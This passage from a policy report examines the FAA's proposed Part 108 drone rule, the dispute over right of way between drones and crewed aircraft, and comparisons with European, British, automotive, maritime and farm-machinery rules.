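AIN's *NBAA* (2025) states that operators need a waiver or an exemption for each flight beyond visual line of sight, but a single approval can cover many flights. According to Aerospace America, the security company Titan Protection has a nationwide waiver to fly up to 50 feet above the ground or the tallest object on a property. Its main safeguard is staying where other aircraft rarely fly. Its drones have no detect-and-avoid system, and its president said that omitting one keeps costs down.

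In April 2026, the FAA explained how it would use a newer power to waive any of its regulations for drones. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) notes that applicants must still show that safety would not suffer, but no longer have to show that the flights would benefit the public.

### What Part 108 would change

The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 to replace most of these individual approvals with general rules. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds could fly out of sight at or below 400 feet. In larger operations, a "flight coordinator" would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary, but would not need a pilot's certificate or a view of the sky. The drones would have to detect and avoid cooperative aircraft automatically.

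The most disputed part is the proposed right-of-way rule, summarised in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). A drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless one of four exceptions applied. Class B and C airspace, listed in the table, surrounds busy airports, and Category 5 covers the most densely populated areas.

| Crewed aircraft | Who yields | Must the drone be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast? |
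|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative | Drone | Only in the areas in the next two rows |
| Silent, in Class B or C airspace | Drone | Yes |
| Silent, over a Category 5 area | Drone | Yes |
| Silent, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport elsewhere | Drone | No |
| Silent, anywhere else | Crewed aircraft | No |

The fourth row contains a gap, because the drone would have to yield to an aircraft it might have no way to detect. The proposal also bars drones from interfering with airport traffic, and an operator could comply with that by planning routes that avoid airports. Such routes would not help with an aircraft landing somewhere unexpected.

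There may be another exception, for "shielded" areas close to structures such as power lines. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents 300,000 American pilots and owners, reads the FAA's explanation as giving drones priority in these areas even over aircraft that broadcast their position (AOPA, 2025). The crop-spraying pilot who met a drone while about to fly under a power line was working in such an area.

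The timetable has slipped repeatedly. DroneXL (2026) reported that the FAA missed an executive order's deadline of 1 February 2026, and blamed the dispute over right of way. The FAA had reopened that question for comment only days earlier, which supports this explanation. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the final text went to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July but was not public. According to AVweb, it was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress. The final rule may differ from the proposal.

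### What the commenters want

The FAA counted about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. (The counter in the FAA (2025) entry in the Federal Register shows more than a million, a discrepancy that the entry does not explain.)

Pilots' groups object that the proposal would make the wrong aircraft give way. Existing rules generally give right of way to the less manoeuvrable aircraft, and AOPA points out that many drones can stop and hover. In General Aviation News (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) added that a balloon may be unable to avoid a drone even with plenty of warning. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA) wrote in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

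Their best argument is that if a rule requires pilots to yield to drones and a pilot doesn't see one, neither aircraft will give way. AOPA cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled the chance of spotting a small drone from an aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots. The chance was far below 50 per cent in every case, and well under 10 per cent for drones like those hobbyists fly.

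Supporters reply that pilots would have a choice. Aviation Week's *Viewpoint* argues that broadcasting would remain optional at low altitude, and that a pilot who broadcasts would usually keep priority. The incentive makes sense, since an aircraft that broadcasts is much easier to avoid. But a pilot who is unlikely to see a small drone can't realistically give way to it, so the remaining options are to buy a transmitter or accept the risk.

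Drone companies do not agree with one another. Ambrose, in *Rulemaking Watch*, summarised the arguments that followed the reopening in January 2026:

| Organisation | Crewed aircraft at low altitude | Drones flying out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| AOPA | Keep right of way; no compulsory transmitters | Detect all aircraft in all airspace |
| Amazon Prime Air | Become electronically visible | Detect silent aircraft as well |
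| Commercial Drone Alliance | Must broadcast below 500 feet | Yield to aircraft that broadcast |
| Small UAV Coalition | Must broadcast below 500 feet to keep priority | Yield to aircraft that broadcast |
| Wing | Could use portable devices | No compulsory detection of silent aircraft |

Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, argues that sensors to detect silent aircraft add weight and complexity that their benefits don't justify in every type of operation. Other commenters told the FAA that the technology is prohibitively expensive and its safety value unproven. The weight objection is reasonable for a small delivery drone but much weaker for one near the proposed limit of 1,320 pounds. American rules long used that weight as the maximum for light sport aircraft with people on board, so a drone that heavy can carry a camera.

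Amazon left the Commercial Drone Alliance over this issue in March 2026. It said in a letter, described in Reuters' *Amazon unit withdraws from drone trade group, raises safety concerns* (2026), that its system had avoided two potential mid-air collisions in more than 70,000 flights. The Star's version of the story (2026) adds that one involved a helicopter that was not broadcasting as required. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 10,000 flights to one in 290,000. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that either encounter would have ended in a collision. Amazon would also gain commercially if competitors had to buy equipment it already has.

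AOPA raised a counterexample in which two Amazon drones reportedly hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other on 1 October 2025. It declined to speculate about the cause. The drones hit a crane rather than an aircraft, but the crashes are a reminder that carrying a detection system does not guarantee that a drone will avoid an obstacle.

### Compulsory broadcasting or compulsory detection

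Some commenters said that requiring crewed aircraft to broadcast was the only workable way to reduce the risk of collision. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost and burden. To compare the two mandates, it helps to extend the earlier example, in which the drone had a risk ratio of 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast.

| Requirement | Share of encounters with a working broadcast | Risk ratio against silent aircraft | Overall risk ratio |
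|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 1 | 0.385 |
| Crewed aircraft must broadcast | 95% | 1 | 0.22 |
| Drones must detect silent aircraft | 75% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Both | 95% | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The two mandates produce almost the same average, and imposing both gains little over imposing one. But compulsory broadcasting matches compulsory detection only if about 96 per cent of encounters involve an aircraft that is transmitting properly. If that share were 85 per cent, the overall ratio would be 0.30.

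Reaching 96 per cent would be difficult. AOPA estimates that at least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system, compared with a registered fleet of just over 200,000. Battery-powered portable devices could serve many of these aircraft, but some pilots would not buy one and others would forget to charge theirs.

The average also doesn't show how risk differs between pilots. If only broadcasting is compulsory, a pilot whose transmitter is missing or broken still faces a risk ratio of 1. AOPA argues that the FAA has traditionally protected such pilots, the "lowest common denominator", and compulsory detection is clearly better by that criterion.

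Linking right of way to a transmitter creates another problem when the transmitter fails silently, as the Army helicopter's did before the Washington collision. A pilot who believes the device is working would expect any drone to yield, but the drone would receive no signal and continue. Under the proposal, the drone would have right of way without the pilot knowing it. In January 2026, the FAA asked whether devices should have to indicate a malfunction. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) supports this but warned that more alerts could distract pilots and that the devices could make them less careful about watching for other aircraft.

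### The European and British approaches

Under European Union law, too, pilots flying in the lowest-risk category must normally keep the drone in sight and scan the surrounding airspace. For riskier flights, EASA accepts either visual observation or detection equipment, which must perform better where more air traffic is expected. This ties the equipment requirement more closely to local risk than the American proposal, which bases its detection requirement on the class of airspace and the population below.

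Since January 2023, Europe has also required pilots of crewed aircraft to make themselves electronically visible in designated drone traffic zones, called U-space, unless air traffic control is providing them with a service. They can use an ADS-B transmitter, a low-power radio or a mobile-network device. Outside these zones, drone rules do not require a glider pilot to buy a transmitter.

Britain has relied on a location-based policy and a subsidy. The policy, developed by its Civil Aviation Authority, covers flights in an "atypical air environment", where crewed aircraft are unlikely to be, such as within 100 feet of a building or 50 feet of a power line. This resembles the American idea of shielded areas and has the same weakness, that crewed aircraft may still be there. A rebate scheme launched in 2020 paid half the cost of a pilot's electronic visibility device, up to £250.

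### A receiver in the cockpit

Since the Washington collision, the NTSB's call for ADS-B In has gained support in Congress. AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reported that leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees agreed in principle on 17 November 2026 to require a receiver in civil aircraft that must already carry a transmitter. The House had passed the ALERT Act and the Senate had passed the ROTOR Act, and both chambers still had to approve a common text.

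The Senate bill would give owners until the end of 2031. According to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026), most private aircraft under 12,500 pounds could use cheaper options, including portable receivers. ALPA prefers equipment built into the flight deck, with visual and audible alerts. The Army crew's tablets illustrate its concern, because their alert could not reach the crew's helmets. But a cheap portable receiver is better than none, and it is reasonable to require more of an airliner carrying 64 people than of a two-seater.

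Rules for military aircraft were still under negotiation, a significant omission after a collision with an Army helicopter. A receiver also would not help pilots avoid most drones, which do not use ADS-B Out, so a pilot who had to give way under Part 108 would still have to find the drone by eye.

The FAA has reduced its reliance on pilots' eyesight without requiring new equipment. AVweb's *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent* reported that, from 24 December 2026, controllers may no longer use visual separation when a helicopter crosses arriving or departing traffic in certain busy airspace, and must keep the aircraft apart by other means. The restriction had applied on an interim basis since March, whereas a receiver mandate would take years to reach the whole fleet.

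### The braking standard for new cars

A 2024 NHTSA standard requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks, and most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The driver remains responsible for watching the road.

NHTSA's cost-benefit estimates strongly favour the standard. The agency estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million a year, or about $23 per vehicle. It put the net benefit at $5.8 to $7.3 billion. Even at the low end of that range, the benefits would exceed the cost if they were only a tenth as large as estimated. This margin matters because the measured reduction in pedestrian crashes has been modest so far. The low cost assumes that most cars already have suitable hardware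 and mainly need better software. If that is wrong, the estimated benefits would still cover a cost of about $400 per vehicle.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade group, challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. It supports automatic braking but argues that available technology cannot reliably meet the 62 mph requirement, and that cars would brake much earlier than drivers expect. At 62 mph, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 63 metres to stop, so it must commit to braking 2.3 seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. Many drivers would still be planning to change lanes at that point. The objection is serious, but it concerns the speed at which the car must avoid contact and does not justify leaving automatic braking optional.

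### Lookouts at sea and drivers on farms

The international collision regulations for ships require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" at all times, and by every other available means that suits the conditions. Radar therefore supplements the lookout but does not replace it. Ships of 300 tons or more on international voyages must also carry radar and a transmitter that broadcasts their position. Small boats often have no transmitter, so the sea has non-cooperative traffic too.

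Autonomous ships raise the question of whether cameras and microphones count as sight and hearing. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, scheduled a voluntary code for these ships in 2026 and a compulsory one to take effect in 2032. The groups preparing the codes agreed that every ship must have a human master, who need not be on board, and chose to set goals rather than prescribe devices. A voluntary period lets regulators gather evidence before they decide what performance to require, but it leaves national authorities to judge the first ships case by case.

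California has been stricter about farm machinery. Its workplace safety rules require an operator at the controls of self-propelled equipment while it is moving. One exception lets the operator walk nearby if a furrow guides the machine, it travels at no more than 2 mph, and its controls are within 10 feet. Monarch Tractor, which makes a tractor that can drive itself, petitioned to change the rule, but the state's safety standards board rejected the petition in 2022.

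The rule guarantees that an operator is present, but not that the operator is attentive. It also keeps that person close to the machine's hazards, such as rollovers and pesticide spray. Its advantage is that a worker in the next row does not have to rely on sensors that have not been proven to detect a person crouching among vines. A test of that ability would give manufacturers a way to earn an exemption, which a fixed operator requirement does not.

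### Who should pay

AOPA argues that drone operators should bear the cost because they are newcomers. It notes that aircraft owners already pay taxes and fees into the fund that supports American aviation. Drone companies reply that a transmitter on each crewed aircraft could cost less than a sensor on every drone.

Both can be right, because which solution is cheapest and who should pay for it are separate questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that either 50,000 aircraft would each need a $500 device or 100,000 drones would each need a $2,000 sensor. The devices would cost $25 million and the sensors $200 million, so drone operators could pay for every device and still save $175 million. The FAA offered a rebate ahead of its 2020 requirement for ADS-B Out, and AOPA wants a similar one for portable devices. AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* reported that a coalition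 of crewed-aviation groups had asked the FAA to consider paying for the devices. But relying on devices instead of drone sensors would leave pilots less protected when a device fails, and a full comparison has to account for that.

### Required results or named devices

At the FAA's listening sessions in January 2026, some participants argued that rules should set the required performance, not the technology, because drone equipment is changing quickly. Amazon takes a similar view. UAS Vision's *Amazon Comments on Proposed FAA Drone Regulations* reports that the company asks for detection in more airspace but does not want its own onboard cameras to be mandatory for everyone.

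This works well for detection, since an approaching glider is equally safe whether the drone finds it by radar or by camera. It works less well for broadcasting, because a transmitter is useless if the other aircraft cannot receive its signal. The trade association AUVSI therefore wants a single standard based on ADS-B. AOPA wants every drone to carry its own receiver, because the proposed portable devices would transmit only between aircraft, and a drone that gets its traffic data from ground stations would miss their signals.

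Performance standards also need a credible test. ASTM's risk ratios depend on simulated encounters, while NHTSA can drive a car at a dummy and check whether it stops. Compliance is easier to inspect when a rule requires a specific device, but the inspector learns only that the device is installed.

### The cost of waiting

In its January notice, the FAA asked whether any suitable alternative to ADS-B Out was available, and how soon devices could reach the market once it approved a standard. The proposal thus let pilots keep their right of way by using a device they might not be able to buy when the rule took effect. AOPA and its allies want the devices tested and widely available first, perhaps through a phased introduction.

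Delay has different consequences for existing and new hazards. Airliners and helicopters already share crowded airspace, so each year without ADS-B In leaves a known risk in place, as the long delay to positive train control did on American railways. Routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight have mostly not begun. Postponing them deprives customers and businesses of a service and may delay some safety benefits, such as replacing low-flying inspection helicopters, but it also prevents new drone traffic that other aircraft cannot yet avoid. The case for waiting until the equipment works is therefore stronger for Part 108 than for the ADS-B In mandate.

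### People who did not agree to the risk

A customer who orders a parcel by drone accepts some risk in return for a benefit that balloon pilots on the delivery route and the people below don't get. AOPA finds it disturbing that a drone with nobody on board could have priority over an aircraft carrying people. It also asks why priority should depend on how many people live below. A collision over a city endangers more people on the ground, which supports stricter requirements there, but the pilot is in as much danger over a field.

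Consent cannot mean that everyone has a veto, because then crewed aircraft could not fly over houses either. Public comment lets affected people state their views, though pilots' associations are much better equipped to use it than the people under a delivery route. A more practical principle is that newcomers should not increase the risk others already face. Harrison, who works for the helicopter industry's association, judges Part 108 by whether it preserves an equivalent level of safety for existing airspace users.

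Compulsory detection makes the drone operator responsible for meeting that principle, while compulsory broadcasting requires the people exposed to the new risk to help control it. A rebate could cover most of their expense, but they would also have to transmit their position wherever they flew, so the EAA wants any such device to be anonymous.
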